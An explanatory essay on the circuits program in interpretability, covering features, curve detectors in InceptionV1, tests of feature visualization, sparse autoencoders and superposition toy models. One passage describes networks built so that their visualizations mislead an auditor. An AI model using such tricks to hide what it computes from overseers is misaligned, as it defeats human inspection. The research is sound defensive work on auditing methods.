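# Features, circuits and universality: the founding hypotheses of the circuits program and how they fared

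## What did the circuits program claim in 2020?

The circuits program tries to explain artificial neural networks by picking out units inside a trained network, working out what each one responds to, and tracing how the connections between them produce the network's behaviour. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) set out the program's three founding claims: features are the basic units of neural networks and correspond to directions; features connect through weights into circuits that people can understand; and similar features and circuits form in different networks. All six authors worked at OpenAI, and the essay opened a series of short articles in Distill, an online machine-learning journal. The work has since grown into a field called mechanistic interpretability, which now studies language models more than the image classifiers it began with.

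### Neurons, weights and directions

A neural network turns an input, say the pixels of a photograph, into an output, say the name of the animal in it, by passing numbers through a stack of layers. Each layer consists of many small units, the neurons. A neuron multiplies every number it receives from the layer below by a weight, adds up the products, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. In the network that Olah and colleagues studied, that function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces any negative sum with zero:

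activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. The result is the neuron's activation, and researchers say that a neuron "fires" when its activation is well above zero. For example, if a neuron has weights of 2 and −1 and no constant, inputs of 3 and 4 give an activation of 6 − 4 = 2. Inputs of 1 and 4 give −2, which the ReLU turns into 0. One neuron excites another if the weight between them is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative.

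A training procedure sets these weights, starting from random values and adjusting them over many examples to reduce errors. Because nobody chooses the weights by hand, engineers can read every number in a finished network without knowing what any of them is for.

The activations of a layer form a vector, a list with one entry per neuron. A direction is a weighted combination of those entries. If three neurons have activations of 2, 0 and 4, the direction (0.5, 0, 0.5) has the value 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 3. The direction (0, 1, 0) gives the activation of the middle neuron. Every neuron is a direction in this sense, but most directions combine several neurons. Much of the later dispute is about this difference. Someone who inspects neurons one at a time will probably miss a meaningful quantity that lies along a direction mixing hundreds of them.

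### InceptionV1

The worked examples in the 2020 essay come from InceptionV1, an image classifier. *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) described it as GoogLeNet, their entry in that year's contest on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Entrants had about 1.2 million training images, each with one of 1,000 labels. Seven versions of the network working together won the contest, with the right label among their five best guesses for all but 6.67% of the test images. Some of the labels are very similar, such as Siberian husky and Eskimo dog. Olah and colleagues say about a hundred of the labels are for dogs, so they were not surprised to find so many neurons that respond to dogs.

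InceptionV1 is a convolutional network. Each neuron receives input from a small window of the layer below, and the network applies the same weights at every position, so a neuron that responds to ears does so wherever they appear in the picture. The network has a few ordinary layers followed by nine modules, which Szegedy and colleagues label 3a and 3b, 4a to 4e, and 5a and 5b. Each module applies windows of several sizes side by side and joins the results. Module 3b, for example, outputs 480 numbers at each position in a 28 × 28 grid. Circuits researchers count these as 480 neurons, one for each set of weights, rather than 376,320. Distill's introduction to the series counts around 10,000 neurons in the whole network, few enough for a group of people to go through one by one.

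### Transformers

Later tests of the three claims mostly used language models, which are usually transformers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues extended the program to transformers in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), working with Olah, who was by then at the AI company Anthropic. They compared understanding a transformer to recovering readable source code from a compiled program, and concluded that the circuits approach needed significant rethinking before it would work on language models.

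A transformer language model predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. It first converts each token into a vector. Elhage and colleagues call this vector the residual stream as it runs through the model. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back in, so at any depth the stream equals the original token vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. A final matrix turns the stream into a score for every possible next token.

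Two sorts of layer alternate. An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel, and each head moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. At position i in the text, a head adds this to the stream:

output at i = A(i,1)·Wx₁ + A(i,2)·Wx₂ + … + A(i,i)·Wxᵢ

Here xⱼ is the residual stream at position j, A(i,j) is the share of the head's attention that goes from token i to token j, and W is a fixed matrix that determines what the head copies and in what form. A researcher can therefore study where a head attends separately from what it copies.

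The other sort, the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, consists of ordinary neurons and processes each token position separately. MLP layers hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and each typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues had made so little progress in understanding MLP layers that they left them out of the small models they analysed, which they called a major weakness of their work.

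No single coordinate of the residual stream is special, because every layer reads from the stream and writes to it through matrices. One could rotate the stream, rotate all those matrices to match, and the model would behave exactly as before. Individual neurons in an MLP layer are special, because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately. Anyone looking for features in the residual stream therefore has to look for directions from the start.

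### The claims as first worded

Olah and colleagues stated them as follows:

1. "Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks. They correspond to directions."
2. "Features are connected by weights, forming circuits."
3. "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks."

Of both features and circuits they added that people can study and understand them rigorously.

*Zoom In* defines a feature as "a scalar function of the input", that is, any rule that assigns one number to each input. Under this definition, every neuron is a feature, and so is every other direction. The glossary adds that in the essay the features of a neural network are directions, which makes part of the claim true by definition. The empirical claim is about meaningful features. A meaningful feature "genuinely responds to an articulable property of the input", such as a curve or a floppy ear, even if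 it does so noisily. Citing what it describes as thousands of hours of studying neurons, *Zoom In* claims that neurons (or in some cases other directions) are typically meaningful in this sense, which allows for exceptions. Most later work uses "feature" for the property that the network represents, and under that usage it is an open question whether each feature has its own direction.

"Zoom In" describes features as directions rather than neurons because some neurons in InceptionV1 respond to several unrelated things. It calls these neurons polysemantic. One in module 4e, labeled 4e:55, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The paper suggests that a network may store more features than it has neurons, which it calls superposition.

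"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" defines a circuit as "a computational subgraph of a neural network". Its nodes are features and its edges are the weights between features in adjacent layers. When both nodes are single neurons, the edge is the weight that joins them. When they are directions, the edge is the number produced by multiplying the weight matrix between the two layers by one direction on each side. In a convolutional network, an edge is a small grid, for instance 5 × 5, with one weight for each relative position of the two neurons. Many of the circuits the program studied had fewer than a dozen features, though the definition allows far larger ones.

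Universality requires more than a statistical resemblance between networks, because two neurons in different models can fire on much the same images and still be different features, such as a detector of fur texture and a detector of whole dog bodies. *Zoom In* said that establishing the claim would require characterising several features over several layers, finding them again in many models, and showing that the same pattern of weights connects them each time. It did not do this, and it called its own evidence for universality anecdotal.

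### Why they stated the claims so strongly

Olah and colleagues modelled their list on an early version of cell theory that Theodor Schwann gave in 1839, which made three claims. The first two were that the cell is the unit of structure and organisation in living things, and that it is both a distinct entity and a building block of organisms. Biologists still accept both. The third, that cells form freely, somewhat as crystals do, turned out to be badly wrong. Olah and colleagues concluded that a strong statement of what one suspects is worth making even if part of it later fails, and they called their own claims "deliberately speculative".

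They also meant the claims both as empirical descriptions of neural networks and as normative advice about how to study them. If some features turned out not to be directions, a strict empirical reading of the claim about features would be false, but the advice to start by looking for directions might still be sound. This double reading is reasonable for a young field, but it makes the claims harder to refute, because a defender can always fall back on the advice when the description fails.

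### What depended on each claim

According to Zoom In, circuits research could not survive if either the claim about features or the claim about circuits failed. The weight between two neurons can't be interpreted without knowing what each neuron responds to, so circuits can be understood only if features can. Polysemantic neurons already made this difficult. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections that researchers can't consider separately. If the features were understandable but the circuits were not, researchers could catalogue what the network detects but couldn't explain how it builds or uses those features.

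"Zoom In" said that the failure of universality, by contrast, "wouldn't be completely fatal", but would change what kind of research made sense. It compared this to a world in which every species had cells with entirely different organelles and proteins, where biologists might study a few important species and give up on cells in general. If universality held in the strongest sense, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and recognise its entries in one model after another. If it was mostly false, they would have to concentrate on a few models of particular importance to society and hope that these stopped changing every year. The paper also allowed for intermediate cases, where some lessons carry over between models and others do not.

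Some later writers have gone beyond this modest position. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) calls universality a fundamental premise of the field and argues that without it, efforts to understand large language models would be "practically doomed to failure", since each network could have its own procedure for the same task. That seems too strong. A correct account of a circuit in one model stays correct whether or not other models contain the same circuit. Without universality, researchers lose the chance to reuse that work. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) is closer to the original view. It treats universality as unproven, but as something that would greatly speed up laborious research if it held.

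### The standard of proof, and an early doubt

In 2020 interpretability researchers had no agreed way of judging one another's results. Some wanted benchmarks, while others wanted studies of whether an explanation helped its users. Olah and colleagues compared the field to those the historian of science Thomas Kuhn described as not yet having a paradigm. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) still calls the study of language models arguably "pre-paradigmatic". Olah and colleagues proposed studying a network as biologists study an organism, and making falsifiable claims about it.

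Claims about circuits can be tested because circuits are small. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will happen when they edit its weights. InceptionV1, for example, has a neuron that detects cars, and its incoming weights favour windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. If that interpretation is right, turning those grids of weights upside down should produce a neuron that prefers upside-down cars. Any other result would show that the interpretation is wrong. *Zoom In* acknowledged that such a claim covers only a tiny part of what the network does, but suggested that, with enough effort, statements about a whole model's behaviour could be broken down into statements about circuits. Some early readers worried that researchers might explain 95% of a network and miss something important in the rest. One of them suggested rebuilding the network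 from the parts that researchers claim to understand and measuring how much performance drops.

Another early objection was that many very deep image classifiers are residual networks, in which, as in a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total. To one sceptical reader, such networks seemed to rework the data gradually over many layers instead of making decisions in steps a person could follow, so their success counted against the claims. Elhage and colleagues later agreed that a transformer refines this running total, the residual stream, iteratively. But because the stream is a sum, they split it into the contributions of individual heads and neurons and studied those instead of treating the stream as the basic object. Gradual refinement is thus compatible with readable parts, though it does not guarantee them. In 2020 there was little direct evidence. Olah and colleagues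 had found neurons that detect curves, and others that detect a change from coarse to fine texture, in the residual network ResNetV2-50 as well as in InceptionV1. Both are simple visual features of the kind that form in early layers, and the objection is strongest for later layers.

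## What evidence showed readable features in vision models?

In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah and colleagues wrote that many researchers took it almost for granted that trained networks contain meaningful neurons, while many others thought earlier reports of such neurons were mistaken.

### The dispute before 2020

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues gave an early reason for doubt in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). The usual way to interpret a neuron was to find the images that activate it most and look for what they have in common. Szegedy and his co-authors did this for single neurons and for random directions in the same layer, in AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier, and in a small network trained on handwritten digits. In both networks, the top images for a random direction seemed to have as much in common as those for a neuron. For example, one random direction in the digit network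 picked out digits with a round stroke at the top. The researchers concluded that the information lies in the layer's whole space of activations, not in its individual neurons.

The finding that random directions look meaningful is compatible with the claim that features correspond to directions, but it makes the evidence for that claim look much weaker, because we then learn very little from finding that a neuron looks meaningful. However, the resemblance was judged by eye, and only for the few images at the top of each ranking. There are only ten digits, so the top images for almost any direction in the digit network will probably look alike. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) cites earlier work that reached the opposite conclusion, that single neurons match meaningful concepts more closely than random directions do.

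Other researchers had different doubts. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) describes neurons in the later, fully connected layers of an image classifier that respond to a mixture of concepts. An image generated to excite one of them was a hybrid of a yellow dog and a bathtub. In 2018 Ari Morcos and three co-authors suggested that neurons with easily understood features are less important to a network than others, according to a summary by Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. A group of papers also argued that image classifiers rely mainly on texture, local structure or patterns that people can't see. Olah and colleagues thought that many of these papers were more nuanced than their readers realised. They also pointed out that people lacked the vocabulary to distinguish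 an object detector from a texture detector that is highly correlated with the object.

Circuits researchers responded by thoroughly studying one modest kind of feature, the curve detector. Almost everyone accepted that networks contain edge detectors, but many doubted that they contain detectors for ears or faces. Curve detectors fall between the two.

### Seven arguments for curve detectors

InceptionV1 has ten neurons in module 3b that respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels. Each responds most strongly to a different orientation. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that these neurons detect curves, four based on what makes them fire and three based on the weights.

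Feature visualization starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels step by step to increase one neuron's activation. For the curve neurons, it reliably produces images of curves. Because each change is made to increase the neuron's activation, this establishes that the curves themselves cause the firing, not something else that tends to appear alongside curves in photographs. But the method only shows what activates the neuron most strongly.

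Dataset examples show which ordinary images make a neuron fire. The ImageNet images that strongly excite a curve neuron contain curves in the expected orientation, and those that moderately excite it contain flatter curves or curves at a slightly different angle. Checking these images would reveal a common second cause of firing that the optimisation had missed. But photographs contain many things at once. Many of the images that most excite one curve neuron, 3b:379, are of clocks, so the photographs alone can't show that it detects curves rather than clocks.

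Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, also labelled more than 800 images by hand to see what 3b:379 responds to when it fires weakly. The neuron fires on about 11% of inputs, usually only slightly. Strong activations coincided with curves. Clear and imperfect curves together accounted for 55% of the neuron's average output. The researchers attributed the rest to labelling errors and noise. This is plausible, since a closer look at some images revealed faint curves that Cammarata had missed, but a large part of the neuron's output still had no confirmed description.

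The third argument uses drawings of curves with different orientations, curvatures and backgrounds. Each neuron fired only near its expected orientation, and straight lines and sharp corners had little effect. Some simple drawings pushed a neuron 24 standard deviations above its average activation. In a photograph, a neuron might be responding to the object that contains the curve, such as a clock, and drawings avoid this problem. However, they can only test shapes that somebody thinks to draw. The drawings also showed that the neurons are fragile, because tiny changes in orientation or curvature sometimes changed the activation dramatically.

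For the argument from joint tuning, the researchers rotated photographs that excite one curve neuron. As that neuron stopped firing, the one with the next orientation started. If the first neuron were responding to some accidental property of the photographs, there would be no reason to expect a neighbour to take over. Olah and colleagues said that the family of curve neurons covers all 360 degrees, but tests with drawn curves found gaps at some orientations. Cammarata and his co-authors thought that "double curve" neurons, which respond to curves in two different orientations, helped to fill these gaps.

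The remaining arguments depend on circuits. The weights leading into a curve neuron form a pattern that a person can read as a method for detecting curves. Olah and colleagues saw no sign in these weights of a second cause of firing, but they said they did not understand the role of many smaller weights, so a weak second cause could still exist. The neurons in the next layer that rely on curve neurons respond to circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature, as one would expect if the network uses curve neurons to detect curves. The curve response is therefore unlikely to be an unused by-product, although this does not exclude other uses.

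Finally, *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) reported a small network with all its weights set by hand, using only the paper's account of how curve detection works. The network behaved much like the original neurons. This is a demanding test, because a vague or mistaken explanation would probably not produce a working detector. But it shows only that the account is enough to reproduce most of the neurons' behaviour. The trained neurons may also do things that the handwritten version does not.

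Olah and colleagues concluded that curves cause these neurons to fire, that each neuron responds to a different orientation, and that any other cause must be rare or weak. The evidence supports these conclusions. I think the arguments are convincing for these ten neurons, mostly because each could be wrong for a different reason. For example, a misleading photograph would not affect an argument based on the weights.

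### High-low frequency detectors

Curves are an easy case in one respect, because people expected to find them. Researchers who know what they are looking for may find it even when it isn't there, and may be unable to recognise anything else.

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes a feature the team had not predicted. Fifteen neurons in module 3a respond when one side of their window contains a fine pattern and the other side is smooth or blurry. The photographs that activate them typically show a detailed object in focus against a blurred background, such as the metal lattice of a microphone or the tiny feathers on a hummingbird's head. The neurons also fire where there is no boundary between objects, for example at the text of a watermark.

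The researchers tested this much as they had tested the curve detectors. They generated images with a fine pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other, and varied both the angle and the ratio between the two frequencies. Each neuron preferred a limited range of angles, and together the family covered the full circle. Of the 20 neurons in the next module with the strongest connections to these detectors, eight helped detect boundaries of some kind. This makes sense, because a sudden change from sharp to blurry is a useful clue that one object has ended and another has begun.

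The description is not perfect, because the fine-textured half of the visualizations for these neurons contained only greens and magentas. The researchers suspected that some of the neurons feeding the detectors respond slightly more to those colours. Still, the case is good evidence that this method can do more than confirm what researchers already believe, since Olah and colleagues said that these neurons had confused them at first and seemed simple only in retrospect. It is weaker evidence that every confusing neuron has a simple explanation, because we mostly hear about the ones that someone managed to explain.

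### Dog heads

Most of the scepticism was about later layers, where a neuron that seems to detect an object might really be detecting its texture. Olah and colleagues gave the example of a neuron that responds to dog heads seen from any angle. Its feature visualization shows a dog's head with impossible geometry, and the photographs that activate it also show dog heads. Olah and colleagues also suggested creating synthetic examples by rendering a 3D model of a dog's head from different angles.

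"Zoom In" acknowledges that some of its methods take a lot of effort to apply to abstract features, and it relies more on the weights for its example, a dog-head detector. This neuron gets its input from two groups of neurons, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. Earlier neurons in this pathway, which respond to a head joined to a neck, look for the head on the correct side. A detector of fur texture would have no use for this arrangement, so it is the best evidence against the claim that networks see only texture. But this is one neuron, chosen by the people making the argument, and they did not study it in nearly as much detail as the curve family. The evidence for high-level features was therefore much weaker than the evidence for curves.

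### Can people use visualizations to predict a neuron?

All three examples relied on feature visualization and came from researchers with a lot of practice reading it. Borowski and colleagues tested whether it helps other people. They showed participants two photographs, one that strongly activates a neuron in InceptionV1 and one that strongly suppresses it, and asked which one activates it. As a guide, participants also saw reference images for the neuron, either synthetic visualizations or ordinary photographs from the extremes of its activation range.

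In the first experiment, with ten participants, people chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% of the time with photographs. Guessing would give 50%, and people who saw no reference images scored close to that. People were also more confident and about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. In a second experiment, with 23 participants, the gap was wider, with 72% correct for synthetic images and 91% for photographs. So the synthetic images do contain information about the neuron, but photographs are more useful for predicting its response to other photographs.

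The first experiment also addressed the suspicion that researchers publish only their best examples. Borowski and colleagues found no significant difference in how well people did with neurons picked for being easy to interpret and neurons chosen at random. This suggests that the published examples were not unusual, at least on this task. In the second experiment, experts did no better than beginners. The task was deliberately easy, though, because the two photographs came from opposite ends of the neuron's range.

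Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, ran the same kind of test on a much larger scale. They compared nine models to see whether bigger networks are easier to read, as they might be if having more neurons meant that fewer had to do several jobs. The models had between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters and were trained on between one million and 400 million images. The study tested 767 neurons and collected more than 130,000 responses from online workers, about 76,000 of which passed its quality checks.

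People scored around 80% on every model when they had photographs as references. None of the newer models was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, the oldest of the nine, and the most recent designs did slightly worse. Zimmermann and colleagues concluded that people who want readable neurons will have to design models to have them.

The study also made the task harder for two of the models by choosing both photographs from slightly below the top of the neuron's range, such as the 99th percentile. Scores dropped sharply, and with synthetic references they fell almost to chance. I think this is the most important result in the study. People seem to learn what a neuron responds to at its peak but not much about what it does below its peak. The labelling of 3b:379 was also least conclusive there. Both experiments looked at single neurons, so they don't show whether other directions in the same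 layers would have been easier to understand.

### Visualizations that mislead

A visualization can also be wrong about what a neuron detects. In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues built networks in which this happens. They took two neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, one that responds to feathers and another that responds to, say, donuts. They then added a small classifier that tells photographs from synthetic visualizations, and a new neuron that copies the feather neuron when the input is a photograph and the donut neuron when it is a visualization. The new neuron detects feathers in photographs, but its visualization shows a donut.

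They could do this for the entire last layer, and could make the visualizations show the Mona Lisa. Accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A different method made all 512 neurons in one layer of another network, ResNet-50, produce nearly identical visualizations with no loss of accuracy. Whoever built a network could therefore deceive an auditor who relied on visualizations alone.

Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unmodified InceptionV1. They generated visualizations for its last-layer neurons, each of which stands for one ImageNet class, and compared the activity these images produced in every earlier layer with the activity from real photographs of the same class. They scaled similarity so that 1 matches the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 matches that between photographs of different classes. The score was close to 0 for the first two-thirds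 of the network and rose only in the last third. A visualization for a cat class therefore activates the cat neuron through mostly different processing from a photograph of a cat.

Suppose a neuron's activation can be anywhere between 0 and 1, and we know only one image that gives 0 and one that gives 1. For a new image, the safest guess is 0.5, which is never wrong by more than 0.5. Geirhos and colleagues also proved that, for neural networks in general, no method of interpreting those two images can guarantee a smaller error, because many different functions have the same highest and lowest points and differ everywhere in between.

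This result concerns what visualizations can guarantee, and the 82% score shows that they are still useful in practice. But it limits what the argument from causation can establish for curve detectors. The visualization shows that a curve in a synthetic image makes the neuron fire, but we need the photographs, drawings and weights to show that photographs excite it for the same reason. The check on InceptionV1 also used neurons in the last layer, many layers deeper than 3b, so it provides little direct evidence about curves. Geirhos and colleagues recommended using visualizations to explore rather than to confirm, and always combining them with other methods, as Olah and colleagues had advised.

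### The missing curve detectors

The gaps in the curve family raised the question of whether researchers had missed some features by looking at neurons one at a time. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, studied the network again using sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. She trained them on five early layers, using about five billion activations for each. The autoencoders' learned units are called latents.

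Some latents in 3b closely matched the known curve neurons. Others responded to curves at orientations that had no curve neuron. Gorton tested these latents with the same kind of drawn curves that Cammarata had used, and they covered several of the missing orientations. If this is right, the network represents those orientations but spreads them over several neurons, so nobody could find them by inspecting individual neurons.

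Gorton also found that one of the double curve neurons split mainly into three latents, a detector for each of the two curves and another double curve detector. She suspected that the double curve latent was a failure of the method. When she increased the penalty that forces the autoencoder to use few latents at once, that latent became weaker and the two single curve latents became stronger, which supports her suspicion.

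A reasonable label can also be too coarse. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* had used neuron 3b:376 as an example of an object boundary detector. Gorton found that the neuron prefers boundaries with fur on one side, and that the autoencoder separated it into a general boundary detector and one specifically for fur. The original label was correct, but it combined two things that the network may treat separately.

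Gorton called her paper a very early report and offered examples instead of a systematic survey. Her evidence mostly shows what makes a unit fire. She did not trace the weights into the new curve latents or show that later layers use them, as the circuits researchers had done for the original neurons. Orientation is continuous, so a larger dictionary might divide it more finely than the network does. I think this is less likely because the new latents appeared at orientations the original neurons had missed, but tracing the weights would be better evidence.

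### How much of the network this covers

The detailed evidence covers ten curve neurons and fifteen high-low frequency neurons in InceptionV1. These 25 neurons are less than half of one percent of the network, which has roughly seven thousand units by Zimmermann and colleagues' count and around ten thousand by Distill's. The researchers spent months on the curve family, which they had expected to take a week, although they said that a family's basic function is usually clear at a glance.

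They did look at far more neurons less closely, and sorted those in the first five layers into groups, but they could not categorise some of them. One of these responds, according to Gorton, to a mixture of brightness gradients, colour contrasts and fine striped patterns. The best evidence about typical neurons comes from tests of randomly chosen ones. It supports only the weak conclusion that people can usually recognise what excites a neuron most, but often can't predict its more moderate responses. This is enough to reject the view that neurons in vision models are generally meaningless, but it falls well short of showing that each has one meaning. The seven arguments offer little help with a neuron like 4e:55, which responds to both cats and cars. Researchers can describe each of its responses separately, but they still need to explain why the network would combine them in one neuron.

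## How could a network hold more features than it has neurons?

The clearest clue to why neurons like 4e:55 exist came from a slightly earlier part of InceptionV1. The car detector in module 4c, whose weights detect windows above wheels, seems to respond only to cars. Olah and colleagues found that the next layer spreads this car feature over several neurons that seem to be mainly dog detectors, rather than using it to build a better car detector, as one would expect.

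The network already had a clean car neuron before it mixed cars with dogs, so the mixing wasn't simply a failure to separate them. Olah and colleagues concluded that polysemantic neurons are in some sense deliberate. They thought superposition lets the network keep more neurons free for important tasks. As long as cars and dogs don't appear in the same place, a later layer can still recover which one is there.

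This was a hypothesis. The researchers did not measure how often cars and dogs occur together or what the network gains by mixing them. In 2026, one of them argued that people had misread this kind of evidence. But the idea that a layer can hold more features than it has neurons doesn't depend on this one circuit.

### Nearly orthogonal directions

Suppose a layer stores each feature as a direction, and its activation vector is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's value. The next layer can read a feature by computing a weighted sum of the neurons' activations, known as the dot product of the activation vector and the feature's direction. If two features' directions are orthogonal (at right angles), their dot product is zero, so neither feature affects the reading of the other.

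A space with n dimensions has room for at most n directions that are all orthogonal to each other. If the directions can overlap slightly, the number that fit grows exponentially with n. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) gives a short proof of this standard result. The proof uses vectors whose entries are +1/√n or −1/√n, with the signs chosen at random. The dot product of two such vectors is an average of n random signs, which mostly cancel. The chance that its absolute value exceeds a tolerance μ is at most 2·exp(−nμ²/2).

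For example, if we draw ten billion such vectors in 10,000 dimensions, the chance that any pair overlaps by more than 0.1 is below 2%. Doubling the dimensions roughly squares the number of vectors, but this exponential growth gives little benefit when there are fewer dimensions. With 1,000 dimensions, the same calculation guarantees only about a dozen vectors, far fewer than the thousand exactly orthogonal ones that would fit.

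Small overlaps cause interference, which means that reading one feature also picks up a little of every other active feature. One overlap of 0.1 does little harm, but if fifty other features are active and all the overlaps have the same sign, the interference adds up to 5, far more than a feature with a value of 1. So the number of features a layer can usefully hold depends on how many are active at once. Researchers call features sparse if each one is rarely active.

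### Superposition and polysemantic neurons

Superposition and polysemantic neurons can each occur without the other. In a layer with two neurons and two features, the feature directions can be orthogonal to each other but at 45 degrees to the neurons. Both neurons then respond to both features, so they are polysemantic, but there is no superposition because the layer has only as many features as neurons and the features don't interfere. An Alignment Forum post, *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, lists this case along with features that the network doesn't represent linearly and representations that don't consist of separate features. Polysemantic neurons can also arise by accident. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) describes work in which random starting weights, regularization and noise pushed several features onto one neuron early in training, even though there were enough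 neurons for each feature to have its own.

For this reason, recent definitions of superposition use feature directions instead of neurons. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) requires that each feature's direction overlap with that of at least one other feature in the set, and that some decoder be able to recover each feature's value to within a stated error. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) adopts essentially the same definition. Under this definition, the dog neurons that also represent cars are consistent with superposition but don't establish it, since nobody had a list of the layer's features and their directions.

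### The toy model

In a trained image classifier, nobody knows the true features in advance. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, avoided this problem by making up the features themselves. Each input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. Each number is zero with probability S (the sparsity) and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1. The model compresses the list into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and tries to reconstruct it:

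h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of the matrix W is the direction of feature i, so h is the sum of the active features' directions, as above. Wᵀ reads each feature back along its own direction, and b is a constant for each feature. Training adjusts W and b to minimise the loss:

L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

The sum runs over all features and inputs. Iᵢ is the importance of feature i, which weights the error on that feature.

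Without the ReLU, the best the model can do at any level of sparsity is keep the m most important features, one in each of its m dimensions, and drop the rest. With the ReLU, the model does the same when features are dense, meaning often active. In one experiment with 20 features and five dimensions, the model with dense features represented only the five most important. As the features became sparser, it represented more of them by letting their directions overlap. The less important features were the first to overlap.

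When only one feature is active, the ReLU completely removes any negative interference with other features. A negative bias b lets it remove small positive interference too. The loss is a weighted sum of the errors on inputs with no active features, one active feature, two, and so on. When features are very sparse, inputs with more than one active feature are so rare that errors on them add little to the loss.

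The smallest case has two features in one dimension. The model can store only one of the features, or it can store both in opposite directions, so that h = x₁ − x₂. When only the first feature is active, h is positive, and when only the second is active, h is negative, so ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h) recover both values. If both are active with equal values, they cancel and the model loses both. Shi and colleagues calculate that, as the features become very sparse, a ReLU decoder explains nearly all the variance of both features, while a linear decoder explains at most half.

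Elhage and colleagues varied the importance of the second feature from 0.1 to 10, and how often the features were active from always to 1% of the time. They found abrupt changes in the best solution, which they called phase changes. Each solution has its own loss, and the best solution switches directly from one to another when the second's loss drops below the first's. In this model, a slight change in a feature's frequency or importance may therefore take it from being absent to sharing a dimension.

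### Five features in two dimensions

Suppose five equally important features have to share two dimensions. Elhage and colleagues found that when each feature was active 5% of the time, the best trained model arranged them as a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, and other pairs are 144 degrees apart. The dot product of two vectors of equal length is their squared length times the cosine of the angle between them. That cosine is 0.309 for neighbours and −0.809 for other pairs.

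We can choose the length of the vectors and the bias b so that the model exactly recovers any one feature with a value of 1. The feature itself reads 1 if b plus the squared length equals 1, and its neighbours read 0 if b plus 0.309 times the squared length equals 0. Solving these two equations gives a squared length of 1.447 and a bias of −0.447. The table shows the readings before the ReLU, with the features numbered in order around the pentagon.

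| Features with value 1 | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 only | 1.00 | 0.00 | −1.62 | −1.62 | 0.00 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.45 | 1.45 | −1.17 | −2.79 | −1.17 |
| 1 and 3 | −0.17 | 0.45 | −0.17 | −1.17 | −1.17 |

In the first row, the ReLU removes the negative numbers and the reconstruction is perfect. In the second row, the model outputs the right two features, but both values are too high. In the third row, the ReLU removes the readings of both active features and leaves only feature 2, which is inactive, at about 0.45.

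A better decoder would not reliably fix the third case. The directions of features 1 and 3 add up to a vector that points exactly along feature 2, with 0.618 times its length, so the two numbers in h are the same as if feature 2 alone were present with a value of 0.618. A decoder can only guess between the two cases, and if features are sparse, the better guess is that only one feature is active.

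If each feature is independently active 5% of the time, about 90% of the inputs with any active feature have exactly one, and the pentagon reconstructs those well. If each is active half the time, only about 16% of such inputs have exactly one. Suppose active features always have a value of 1. At 5%, the pentagon's average squared error, summed over the five features, is about 0.03. A model that gives two features their own dimensions and always outputs the average for the other three has an error of about 0.14. At 50%, the pentagon's error is about 1.5 and the simpler model's is 0.75. So the pentagon's error is about a fifth of the simpler model's when features are sparse, but twice as large when they are dense.

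The example is simpler than the experiment, in which feature values varied between 0 and 1. With the numbers above, the model would output 0.28 for a feature with a value of 0.5, and zero for any value below 0.31. A trained model has to balance errors like these against interference.

### Polygons, neurons and larger models

Elhage and colleagues measured how much room each feature gets by its dimensionality, the squared length of its vector divided by the sum of the squared overlaps of all the vectors with its direction. A feature with its own dimension scores 1, one of an opposite pair scores 1/2, and a corner of the pentagon scores 2/5. In models with 400 identical features and 30 dimensions, the scores clustered at fractions that match regular shapes, such as 3/4 for a tetrahedron and 2/3 for a triangle. These shapes resemble solutions to the Thomson problem in physics, which concerns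 how electrons spread out on a sphere.

If one of the five features in the pentagon becomes more frequent, the others move away from it. If it becomes rare enough, the model drops it and stores the other four as two opposite pairs. Elhage and colleagues suspected that some of this geometry was "too elegant to be true" outside their toy model. This seems right, because real features differ in importance and frequency. Also, two-dimensional models often ended training in worse arrangements, so the researchers had to train several and keep the best.

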